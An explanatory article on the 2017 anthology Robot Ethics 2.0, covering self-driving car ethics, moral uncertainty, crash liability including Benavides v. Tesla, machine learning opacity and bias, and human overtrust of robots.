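# Robot Ethics 2.0: From Autonomous Cars to Artificial Intelligence (2017)

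## What is Robot Ethics 2.0, and how did its agenda change from the 2012 volume?

*Robot Ethics 2.0: From Autonomous Cars to Artificial Intelligence* is an anthology of 24 chapters on the moral, legal and social questions about building, using and living with robots. Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and Ryan Jenkins, of the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), edited it, and Oxford University Press published it in October 2017. Lin, Abney and the roboticist George Bekey edited its predecessor, *Robot Ethics: The Ethical and Social Implications of Robotics*, which MIT Press published in 2012.

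In Oxford's abstract of the book (2017), the editors define robot ethics as the study of the effects of robotics on ethics, law and policy. Machine ethics is a narrower project within this field, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions themselves. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, makes a similar division between questions about AI systems as tools and questions about AI systems as moral subjects.

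Moral agency and moral status are also easy to confuse. A moral agent is a being that others can rightly hold responsible for what it does. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. On most views, a dog has moral status but is not a moral agent.

### How the book came about

The Cal Poly group studied military robots before it turned to self-driving cars. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) wrote a long report on military robots, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, that covered rules of engagement, the laws of war and robots as "legal quasi-agents". In the group's own list of its work, Cal Poly's *Current and Recent Funded Projects*, the first article on the ethics of self-driving cars dates from July 2013, and two Stanford workshops on the subject followed in June and September 2015.

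The *Call for Papers* by Lin, Bekey and colleagues set a deadline of 15 October 2015 for abstracts, a month after the second workshop, and 1 June 2016 for finished papers of 5,000 to 6,000 words. It listed Bekey as a fourth editor of the new book, but by publication he was only a contributor. The list of eighteen suggested topics fairly reflects what the editors had in mind. Self-driving cars come first, artificial intelligence is seventeenth and religion is last, while war and machine learning are not on the list.

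By the time the book was ready, the editors had more dramatic reasons for it. They wrote of a "second generation of the debates" and cited the campaigns against killer robots and sex robots, a car that had killed its driver, and a police robot that had killed a sniper with a bomb. The group was publishing articles on both deaths in July 2016, a few weeks after the deadline for papers, so the deaths probably explain how the editors presented the book better than what the authors chose to write about.

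Robot Ethics 2.0 is a new collection, although Gizmodo called it a "second edition" in an interview with two contributors. The call for papers described a follow-up volume and required original papers not under consideration elsewhere, and none of the 2012 chapter titles reappear.

### From war to cars

Counting titles is a crude way to compare two books, but the contents lists do show where the weight moved.

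| | 2012 volume | 2017 volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters | 22 | 24 |
| Parts | 8 | 4 |
| Chapter authors | 27 | 38 |
| Titles that name cars or vehicles | 0 | 4 |
| Titles about war or killing | 3 | 1 |
| Titles about love or sex | 2 | 2 |
| Titles that name learning | 0 | 1 |

In the preface to the first volume, which Lin reprinted in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*, the editors described war as perhaps "the most prominent and morally problematic use of robots today". They gave it its own part, right after one on programming ethics into machines that included Buddhist and divine-command approaches. The second volume opens with the questions of who chooses how self-driving cars behave and who is responsible for a crash. War appears in only one chapter title, in a part that also covers love.

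According to the publisher's description of *Robot Ethics 2.0*, the editors also "look beyond the usual suspects for the latest thinking". Judging by names alone, this claim holds up very well, since 34 of the 38 contributors did not write in the 2012 volume. The four who return are Abney, Bekey, Jason Borenstein and Steve Petersen, two of whom had edited the first book. The established figures Noel Sharkey, Peter Asaro, Ryan Calo, Wendell Wallach and Rob Sparrow are all absent. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reviewing *Robot Ethics*, had counted many of the field's "key participants" among the 2012 contributors. The further claim that the new authors bring "truly global perspectives" is harder to test, since a contents page doesn't show where people work or what they trained in.

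The new contributors did not always raise new questions. Antea Anđelić (2017), reviewing *Robot Ethics 2.0* in the journal *Prolegomena*, judged that the first volume had already addressed most of the topics. That seems right, although cars would have been a better example of a new issue than robots for medicine and care, which she includes even though the 2012 book had a whole part on them.

Several chapters fall outside the book's main debates. Adam Henschke (2017), in *The internet of things and dual layers of ethical concern*, treats networked household and industrial objects as something like one robot spread over many places. He argues that designers and lawmakers may have to choose whether to put the objects' physical safety or control of their data first. Leonard Kahn asks whether military robots make armed combat more likely. Jai Galliott takes up the critique of technology by Ted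 Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who sent bombs to people involved in modern technology. Galliott wants a philosophy of technology that puts human ends first.

Abney's own chapter, on space, contains the strangest argument of the four, which is that people should leave exploration to robots, with one exception. As John Danaher (2019) reconstructs the case in *Who Should Explore Space*, robots need no air or food, and losing a probe is not as bad as losing a crew. The exception is a human colony as insurance against extinction, and Abney thinks there may be little time left to establish one.

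The reason comes from J. Richard Gott. If someone observes a process at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls outside the first and last 2.5%. At the early limit, 39 times as much time lies ahead as behind (97.5/2.5); at the late limit, 1/39 as much. Abney dates humanity's career as an interstellar species from August 2012, when the Voyager 1 probe left the solar system. Seven years later, Danaher calculated that this career would last between 66 days and 273 years more. Repeating the calculation in December 2026 gives an upper limit of about 560 years. Such a forecast depends almost entirely on the start date, and this one is the date a robot left the solar system, so its relevance to human survival is not obvious. Danaher also notes that Olle Häggström has rejected this family of arguments as fallacious.

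### Machines that learn

Most of the change between the two volumes concerns cars. The rest is clearest in chapter 22, by Bekey and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, then at Santa Clara University. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots* (Vallor and Bekey, 2017) is about robots whose behaviour no programmer has fully written out.

A programmer can write a rule that makes a car signal 75 metres before a right turn, but no one can write a rule for every loose dog and fallen tree. Machine learning methods shape what a system does by training it on data or experience. Vallor and Bekey explain one of these methods, the neural network, which consists of layers of simple units, or nodes. In a car, the input nodes take in speed, position, light, road conditions and destination, and the output nodes give commands, such as a certain pressure on the accelerator or thirty degrees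 of steering. Hidden layers sit between the input and output nodes. Every connection between nodes has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one node affects the next.

The network learns when an algorithm runs one example after another through it and adjusts its weights until the outputs come close to what a good driver would do. Some hidden nodes may end up responding to a pattern like a cyclist on the right, and the car then slows a little and edges toward the left-centre of its lane, even if no programmer wrote a rule about cyclists. Training starts in simulation and moves to controlled tests in a real car. Some fine-tuning may then happen on public roads, as in Vallor and Bekey's example of Tesla's Autopilot.

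Their ethical argument begins with that last stage. Tesla's customers accept the risk of a car that is still learning, but pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to it. Vallor and Bekey ask whether a company may make these people "unwitting test subjects", perhaps without any public debate or legislation, and whether it owes them compensation if the tests make it rich. A utilitarian, who looks to total welfare, might accept the danger because it could make roads safer later. A Kantian, they write, would regard such sacrifices as fundamentally immoral.

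The Kantian verdict seems too quick, because every driver imposes a small risk on strangers and few Kantians want to ban driving. The Tesla case most plausibly differs because a private firm gains from the risk and nobody asked the people who bear it. A learner driver also practises on public streets, but under a licence that a legislature devised. Bekey had already addressed consent in the 2008 military report, which listed it among the factors that make a risk acceptable, along with the question of who gets to decide.

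Even if the public does agree, trained networks still sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. Vallor and Bekey recall IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. When they wrote, more than a dozen American cancer centres were using a version of Watson to suggest treatments, and they ask how a doctor can tell a brilliant, unexpected suggestion from the medical equivalent of "Toronto". A doctor at least has time to check, while someone supervising a car at speed may not.

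Vallor and Bekey propose that makers release a learning system only when its failure rate in controlled settings is markedly lower than that of the average person doing the same task. This is sensible but weaker than it sounds, because a low failure rate on a test track is poor evidence of how a car will handle potholes, deer and drunk or texting drivers. Vallor and Bekey themselves say that real roads are the best places to discover driving mistakes. They also list who might be responsible when such a system hurts someone, from lawmakers to insurers, and leave the matter to public discussion.

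A short endnote may be the most forward-looking part of Vallor and Bekey's chapter, because it describes a problem that a research field, AI alignment, now works on. Strictly speaking, they write, a network doesn't make errors. It has no grasp of a goal like "promote human safety", so it cannot fall short of that goal by its own standards. What people call its mistake is "a gap or misalignment" between what the code and weights do and what the programmers wanted. Good testing can narrow such gaps, but Vallor and Bekey think it virtually impossible to be sure of removing every one.

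### Why a human supervisor may not help

The obvious remedy is to keep a person in charge. Vallor and Bekey think people have a duty to do so because humans design the machines, but they see several obstacles. Supervisors cost money and slow the system down. And if a machine has a better record than its supervisor, it is unclear what entitles the supervisor to overrule it.

Opacity makes all this worse. Even the makers of a trained network often cannot tell why it gave a particular output, because the output depends on a mass of weights rather than on rules a person could read. Without access to the evidence behind a decision, a supervisor can't judge whether it is sound. One partial fix is to have the system report how confident it is in each choice. This helps with doubtful cases, but much less when the system reports high confidence in a wrong choice.

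Bias in the data is one such case. Vallor and Bekey's main example is a study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues of word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Arithmetic on the lists can solve analogies. To complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x", the system in effect takes the numbers for "computer programmer", subtracts those for "man", adds those for "woman" and finds the nearest word. In the embeddings the researchers examined, that word was "homemaker". These embeddings were trained on a large body of Google News articles, and the researchers remarked that one might have expected them to carry little gender bias because professional journalists had written the articles.

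Vallor and Bekey ask readers to imagine the same system ranking job applicants. They also point out that judges in American criminal courts were already using machine-generated scores that overestimated how often black defendants would reoffend and underestimated it for white defendants. Because people tend to think of computers as objective, such a score can make an old injustice look neutral, and the longer sentences that follow add to the injustice.

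The word study supports Vallor and Bekey's pessimism, but it also counts a little against it, because the researchers found the bias by running calculations on the trained system itself. Vallor and Bekey partly concede that opacity comes in degrees when they suggest that people might train algorithms to expose hidden bias in other algorithms.

Human supervisors are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computerised system. It can arise from time pressure, too much information, or the impression that a machine that does one clever thing can do another. Pedestrians in a garage walked behind a self-parking Volvo, trusting it not to back over them, but the car lacked the optional package that detects pedestrians. In a graver case, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 civilians, after the ship's Aegis system identified the airliner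 as a military jet. The operators had ample information to overrule the identification but did not. Vallor and Bekey note that automation bias is only one possible factor there, and Aegis was not a self-learning robot, but the case does show that people may fail to overrule a machine even when they have the power to do so.

Vallor and Bekey also discuss job losses and the manipulation of lonely people by social machines. Their evidence on jobs includes a course at an American university where students did not notice that one of their teaching assistants, "Jill", was a program. This example seems at odds with their statement near the start of the chapter that no system had passed an unrestricted version of the Turing test. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is a person. Vallor and Bekey count the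 machine as passing if the average judge has no better than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly.

Machines have since met that standard by a wide margin. In experiments with nearly 500 participants in total, Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen had judges chat with a person and a language model at the same time and then pick out the person. Their 2025 results have since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. They were therefore right 27% of the time, well below what guessing would give. Without the character, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in only 36% of the chats, but that still passes under Vallor and Bekey's 70% rule because the judges were right just 64% of the time. ELIZA, a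 rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, failed because judges took it for the human only 23% of the time.

The chats lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a replication, so we can't conclude from them that a model could pass as human for a month. Vallor and Bekey also had doubts about a test based only on appearances, and Bergen now thinks it measures likeness to humans more than intelligence. Likeness is what matters for Vallor and Bekey's argument about misplaced trust.

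### How far the shift went

Judging by its chapter titles, the 2017 volume did not move very far toward machine learning. Of the 24 titles, only Vallor and Bekey's mentions learning. Petersen writes on superintelligence, and Michael LaBossiere and James DiGiovanna write on artificial beings that might have moral status or an identity, but these questions concern what a future machine would be and hardly depend on how it is trained. Elsewhere, the book keeps the older picture of a robot as a device that someone programs with moral instructions. Michał Klincewicz, for instance, considers a program that would combine moral theories with reasoning by analogy, and several of the chapters on cars discuss which theory or setting the car should have.

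Anđelić traces the question of responsibility for crashes, as the book frames it, to the unpredictable behaviour that machine learning brings. On that reading, learning would be relevant to the entire first part, though mostly as background. The move from war to cars was large and deliberate, and one can follow it through the group's workshops and call for papers, but the move from written rules to trained systems had only begun.

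Ken Daley and Robert J. Howell reviewed *Robot Ethics 2.0* warmly in *The Philosophers' Magazine*. They found the authors "concerned but not alarmist" and highlighted Vallor and Bekey's point that a system may be making a mistake a child could spot, or may be detecting something people can't. The group's own list includes a 2018 review in a law and technology journal. Alijauskaitė (2022) reviewed the book in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis* nearly five years after its publication.

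Daley and Howell explain the book's importance with a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, humanity is about to meet a superintelligent alien civilisation and is allowed to write the code by which the aliens will live. The aliens will follow the code faithfully, so the outcome depends on getting it right. The thought experiment fits most of the chapters, but not the one on machine learning, where the problem is that people can decide what they want, train a machine carefully to do it, and still get one that does something else.

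## Who decides how a self-driving car should behave, and who answers for a crash?

Much of the first part of *Robot Ethics 2.0* is about how hard it is to decide what a self-driving car ought to do, even before anyone tries to train it. Daley and Howell, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sum up that part's questions as whether the driver, the manufacturer or the government should choose a car's ethical principles, how to choose them when the right answer is in doubt, and who is liable when the car hurts someone.

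### Programming under moral uncertainty

Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim write about moral uncertainty, which better sensors won't reduce. A programmer could know every physical fact about a coming crash, including who will die if the car swerves and who will die if it doesn't, and still not know whether it is worse to kill one person by swerving than to let two die by staying in lane.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes several rules for acting when we are unsure which moral theory is true. One is to follow the theory that seems most probable and ignore the rest. Another is to pick the action most likely to be permissible, counting every theory with some chance of being true. Both rules ignore how much is at stake. The second would recommend an action with a 49% chance of being an atrocity over one with a 51% chance of being slightly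 wrong.

The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The programmer gives each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. She multiplies each theory's score for an action by her credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend this rule for cases where it can be applied.

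An invented example shows how it works.

| | Credence | Going straight | Swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.6 | −20 | −10 |
| Theory B | 0.4 | −5 | −40 |
| Expected value | | −14 | −22 |
| Expected value with B's scores divided by four | | −12.5 | −10 |

Going straight has an expected value of 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × (−5) = −14, and swerving has an expected value of 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−40) = −22. So the car should go straight, even though the programmer thinks the theory that favours swerving is more likely to be right. This is because swerving is 35 points worse than going straight under Theory B, but only 10 points better under the more likely theory.

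The problem is that the result depends on the units used for each theory's scores. If the programmer divides both of B's scores by four, B still ranks the two actions in the same order, and swerving is still eight times as bad as going straight, but the totals become −12.5 and −10, so the car should now swerve. The verdict flips once B's scores shrink to less than three-sevenths of their original size. Neither theory determines how many of A's units equal one of B's. A utilitarian can count deaths, and someone who believes in an absolute ban on killing the innocent can point out that swerving breaks it, but there is no obvious way to measure a number of deaths and a broken ban on the same scale. A Kantian may also refuse to score the actions at all.

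Philosophers have tried to build a common scale. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available actions as equal for every theory. When there are only two actions, though, this ignores the stakes, which the expected-value rule was meant to take into account. Each theory's gap counts as 1, so the car swerves by 0.6 to 0.4, however terrible swerving is according to B. Others look for a value that the rival theories share, such as welfare, but that doesn't help much when one theory is utilitarian and the other Kantian. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel (2025) rejects the expected-value rule for decisions about which risks people may impose on others.

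A car maker could still use the rule as a check. If the verdict stays the same under any plausible rescaling, the disagreement between the theories doesn't matter much in that case. If the verdict changes, as it does here, the calculation hasn't settled what the car should do. The rule also assumes one decision-maker with one set of credences, but the millions of people who ride in these cars or walk past them will have very different ones.

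### Should owners choose?

Jason Millar thinks the choice should often go to the person in the car. His best-known example is the tunnel problem, which he presented to a general audience in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. The ethics settings Millar discusses in his 2017 chapter would fix in advance how the car trades off such harms.

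Millar draws an analogy with informed consent in medicine. Doctors let the patient decide whether to have chemotherapy, or whether to receive CPR if her heart stops, because these are deeply personal moral questions and imposing an answer would be paternalistic. Millar argues that the tunnel case is also an end-of-life decision for the passenger, so a designer who fixes the answer for everyone commits what he calls "paternalism by design". An old passenger might always choose to save the child, and an animal lover might choose to hit the wall even to spare a deer. Doctors can assume consent in minor matters, so Millar says designers would likewise have to work out which choices are serious enough to need the owner's input.

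The analogy is flawed because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, while a passenger who chooses to hit the child takes someone else's. A reader commenting on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, a post by the philosopher Roger Crisp, suggested a closer comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Millar's analogy works much better for the deer, where the only human life at stake is the passenger's own. It supports letting owners choose a setting that puts themselves at more risk, but not one that shifts risk onto other people.

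Crisp wonders why Millar would still forbid a setting that swerves only to avoid males if the tunnel problem has no right answer. He finds it simpler to suppose that there is a right answer, that we know it only to within a range, and that individuals should choose within that range. He then offers an argument from moral uncertainty for one setting for everybody. Some people think a driver who keeps going kills the child unjustly, while few think a driver who sacrifices herself does anything wrong. To minimise the chance of wrongdoing, then, the driver should swerve, and other things being equal, designers should program cars to do the same when the person in the road is innocent.

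The rule of picking the action most likely to be permissible faces a special difficulty with self-driving cars. Few people object to self-sacrifice, but many would object to a manufacturer sacrificing its customer. Crisp's argument depends on a near-consensus that he loses if the designer makes the decision but regains if the owner picks the setting, so part of Millar's case still holds.

Lin is more comfortable leaving such decisions to companies and regulators. He told CEVAST, a research centre in Prague, that the usual arrangement seemed correct, with companies developing products under market pressure and regulators getting involved when a product could be dangerous. He added that expertise matters. Lin's position looks right for any setting that shifts risk onto strangers, because pedestrians have no part in the sale of a car but can at least vote for the government that regulates it.

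### Do trolley cases matter?

The tunnel problem is one of the thought experiments that philosophers call trolley cases. In Philippa Foot's original, a trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can either kill five workmen on the track ahead or steer onto another track and kill one. Critics complain that such cases distract from the risks of ordinary driving.

Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* objects that a self-driving car acts on incomplete information rather than facing a single choice between two known outcomes. At each moment, it picks an action based on what it observes now, what it observed and did before, and the state it expects to be in next. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich adds that a car going slowly enough to make a real choice will rarely be in a dilemma, and a car going too fast to avoid a dilemma will probably lack the control to choose.

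Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that trolley cases can be useful even if they never happen. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, correctly describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in a wide range of real gases, though no real gas is ideal. A trolley case similarly isolates one feature of an action to test whether it matters morally. In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd on the pavement. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the crowd. If the car accelerates into him, only he dies. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, so something else must matter, presumably the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

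Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk, which needs a probability and a value for each possible outcome. Trolley cases help only with the values, but calculating an expected value requires those values.

Himmelreich points out that engineers now favour neural networks, which don't follow explicit moral rules. Keeling concedes that this rules out moral formulas meant to run inside the car, such as Derek Leben's, which would compare everyone's chances of survival under each action and choose the action whose lowest chance is highest. Keeling would instead use trolley cases to tell the car's designers what makes an action right, and leave the car's calculations to the engineers.

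Keeling is right that imaginary cases can bear on real ones, but the gas analogy makes them look more reliable than they are. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law, but nobody can do that for a moral intuition. In his answer about risk, Keeling also assumes that the wrongness of a risk comes entirely from its possible outcomes. Sven Ove Hansson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, holds instead that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Applying that test means looking at traffic as a whole, so a choice between one victim and five doesn't help much.

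A comment on Crisp's post describes a possible ethics setting for ordinary driving. Suppose manufacturers find that their cars would avoid almost all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by driving at 80% of the speed limit, which makes journeys take 25% longer. Should owners be able to switch the restriction off? The conflict between owners and strangers is the same as in the tunnel case, but it would arise on every trip.

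The debate has since moved somewhat in this direction. *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (2022), an Oxford University Press collection that Jenkins co-edited, still has chapters on trolley problems, some of them about public opinion and machine learning. But a whole part of the book covers other issues, and its publisher lists open questions about traffic that mixes human and automated drivers, the privacy and security of connected cars, and who will benefit and who will bear the congestion and pollution.

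### Who answers for a crash

When a self-driving car hurts someone, the person in the driver's seat may have done nothing. In *Autonomy and Responsibility in Hybrid Systems* (2017), Wulf Loh and Janina Loh spread responsibility over a network of engineers, driver and driving system. They treat the car and its driver as a single hybrid system, with a shared responsibility that differs from the engineers'. But they conclude that as long as the car has something like a driver, she must bear the responsibility for morally relevant decisions that traffic rules don't cover.

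This seems hard on her. She has no time to think in the tunnel, so she could exercise that responsibility only beforehand, by choosing an ethics setting or deciding where to let the car drive itself. Automation bias also makes her less likely to be ready to step in. British legislators have taken the opposite approach to criminal responsibility. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how an authorised car behaves while driving itself.

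In "Imputing Driverhood: Applying a Reasonable Driver Standard to Accidents Caused by Autonomous Vehicles", Jeffrey Gurney proposes judging self-driving cars by the standard courts apply to human drivers. When a person causes a crash, a court asks whether she drove as carefully as a reasonable driver would have. When a product injures someone, the victim usually has to show that it was defective, and for a self-driving car that can mean paying experts to look for a flaw in the software. A reasonable-driver standard could avoid much of this. If a careful person would have stopped at the crossing and the car didn't, the car drove badly, regardless of what happened inside its software. Since a car has no money, somebody else would have to pay, most naturally the manufacturer.

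This is a large practical advantage because trained networks are so opaque. But a human driver is an odd standard for a machine. A car with radar may detect a pedestrian in the dark whom no person could have seen, and it would be strange to excuse the manufacturer when the car hits her anyway. The British act uses a similar standard for a different purpose, deciding which cars may drive themselves. Its safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. EU lawmakers have kept to product liability and made defects easier to prove. Their new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It also requires courts to presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult.

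White and Baum (2017), in *Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology*, argue that existing liability law, perhaps with minor variations, can readily handle current and near-future robots. They expect more trouble from later robots that merit legal personhood, and so could be liable themselves, and from robots that could cause a global catastrophe. Liability works by making someone pay after the harm is done, and after a global catastrophe there might be nobody able to pay and no court to order payment.

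*Benavides v. Tesla* is a good test of their claim about present robots. Insurance Journal (2026) recounts that George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. They were bystanders, like the pedestrians who Vallor and Bekey said had never agreed to the risk.

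In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages and the rest compensation. It was the first federal jury verdict on such a crash. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three technologies: a block on using Autopilot in that area, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business lobby and its allies filed in support of Tesla's appeal, contains the best replies. It argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's safety features, that no car of 2019 would have prevented the crash, and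 that Florida law judges a design by what engineers knew when the manufacturer built the product. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane can also make a car stop for hazards that aren't there, causing the car behind to hit it.

These points are strong against the demand for automatic braking but weaker against the camera, which could have caught McGee's inattention before the intersection. Tesla's marketing also leaves it badly placed to complain when its customers stop watching the road. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the court's opinion before the trial mentioned a 2016 Tesla video that displayed the words "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

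According to the Marquette article, how far companies must go to make their products foolproof is an old question in product liability. This supports White and Baum, since the court could apply ordinary Florida law. Their word "readily" is harder to defend, because the case was still on appeal in July 2026, more than seven years after the crash. The law may also change. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of manufacturers of advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but legislators can file it again. Because Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that McGee had to supervise, the case offers little guidance on crashes in which nobody was supposed to be supervising the car.

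### Skills that automation removes

The last chapter of the part is about what people lose even if the cars work well. Many people feel that doing things by one's own skill is more "authentic", but they seldom explain what this means or why it is desirable. Zoller (2017), in *Skilled Perception, Authenticity, and the Case Against Automation*, looks for an explanation in phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. A skill lets people produce things, but it also lets them perceive what the unskilled miss. For instance, an experienced driver who sees a ball roll out between parked cars immediately looks for a child. Zoller argues that if machines take over skills from driving to cooking, people will no longer be able to see and know certain "niches" of reality, and that this loss deserves moral consideration.

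Bhargava, who co-wrote the chapter on moral uncertainty, also co-wrote *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (Bhargava and Berkey, 2016). The paper argues that under certain plausible conditions, driving an ordinary car instead of riding in a self-driving one will become like driving drunk instead of sober, and therefore wrong. It also argues that a ban on making, selling and buying new ordinary cars would then be justified, for much the same reasons as compulsory vaccination.

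Zoller could accept most of this, because the loss of driving skill can deserve consideration and still weigh less than a stranger's life. Enthusiasts could also keep driving on private tracks. That loss matters more during the transition, while cars still need a person who can take over. Loh and Loh want that person to be responsible for the decisions that traffic rules don't cover, and someone who rarely drives will be worse at making them.

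## When should people trust a robot, and may it deceive them?

Relying on a machine means expecting it to work. Trusting a person usually involves more, because we also expect them to care about our interests, or at least to keep a promise, and we can feel betrayed if they don't. A driver whose brakes fail may be furious with the manufacturer, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by the brakes. Jesse Kirkpatrick, Erin Hahn and Amy Haufler discuss this distinction in their chapter on trust between humans and robots.

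Trust is harder to distinguish from mere reliance when robots are involved. Hannibal (2023), in *The Trust Vulnerability Relation*, explains that researchers began to look beyond reliance because designers deliberately make robots look and behave like agents. Someone who sees a robot as an agent may expect it to look out for her, even if nobody built it to do so.

### Trusting a medical robot too much

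In *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017) worry about overtrust of robots in children's medicine. They say a person overtrusts a robot if she accepts a risk because she believes the robot can do something it can't, or accepts too much risk because she expects the robot to reduce it. Many of their examples involve exoskeletons, powered frames worn to help a patient move. For instance, parents might let their child climb a jungle gym in one, wrongly believing it would protect her from a fall.

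Children have little experience of robots, and much of what they think they know comes from television and the internet. Their parents may be too hopeful about a cure to look closely at a device's limits. Doctors can also defer to machines. Borenstein and colleagues consider an exoskeleton programmed for twenty repetitions and a patient who feels discomfort before the end. They ask whether the doctor will stop the session or assume that the machine's program is right. Supervision gets harder once the child takes the device home, where there are stairs and uneven floors and parents can't watch all day.

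The same researchers, Borenstein, Wagner and Howard, then surveyed 97 parents of children with movement disabilities. *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots* (2018) reports that 62% would typically or completely trust their child to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs, while wearing an exoskeleton. One manufacturer, Ekso Bionics, warns against using its devices on stairs.

This is weak evidence of overtrust. The researchers acknowledge that their question was about trust in the child, and they didn't ask how much the parents would trust the same child without the exoskeleton. The sample is also unusual. Two-thirds of the parents had a graduate degree, and three-quarters said their child had already used an exoskeleton, although the devices are expensive and hard to access.

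The remedies in the 2017 chapter are more convincing than the survey. A robot could flash a warning light, require the user to press a button periodically, or work only when a caregiver is nearby. Borenstein and colleagues also consider having the robot sometimes fail on purpose, because earlier research found that occasional mistakes keep users alert. The timing of these failures would matter a great deal, since an exoskeleton that won't start climbing a ladder may prevent a fall, but one that stops halfway up would almost certainly cause an injury.

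### The robot in the smoke

Howard and Wagner had already helped run the best-known experiment on overtrust, which tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building after seeing it make mistakes (Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues, 2016, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*).

In Georgia Tech's study *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), each volunteer, usually a student, followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing toward an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked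 exit they had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, though half of them had just seen it perform badly. The researchers then tested worse failures on other volunteers. They told some that the robot had broken down, and for some it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) reports that, of all 42 volunteers, 27 of the 29 who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood beside it, as did all 13 who hadn't. The two exceptions must therefore have come from the follow-up trials.

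In their chapter, Borenstein and colleagues take these results to suggest that people may see a robot as infallible. A year later, Wagner was less sure that the experiment had measured trust. When the researchers asked volunteers whether they had trusted the robot, 81% reasoned that they must have, since they had followed it. Several assumed that the smoke was part of the experiment, and many never noticed the exit sign. A person who sees only one way out isn't really deciding whether to trust the robot pointing to it. It would help to know how many people would follow a lit arrow pointing the same way.

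Wagner also describes a study in which people obeyed a robot they didn't trust. A robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Fifteen people recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, and thirteen of them let it in anyway. If people comply even when suspicious, making them more suspicious may not protect them.

There is also little evidence on evacuation. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner knew of only one experiment outside his own group's work that had tested a physical robot on human evacuees, and only about 12% of them followed it. Even so, *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust as one reason to design robots that keep out of people's way in an emergency instead of guiding them.

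### Names and life stories

Kate Darling, of the MIT Media Lab, studies how people treat robots described to them in human terms. In an early, informal session, she asked people to name some robots, play with them, and then torture and kill them. Most people hesitated. Lalji (2015) explains in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* that Darling couldn't draw firm conclusions from this, so she ran a more controlled experiment with hexbugs, small cockroach-shaped robots that move on their own.

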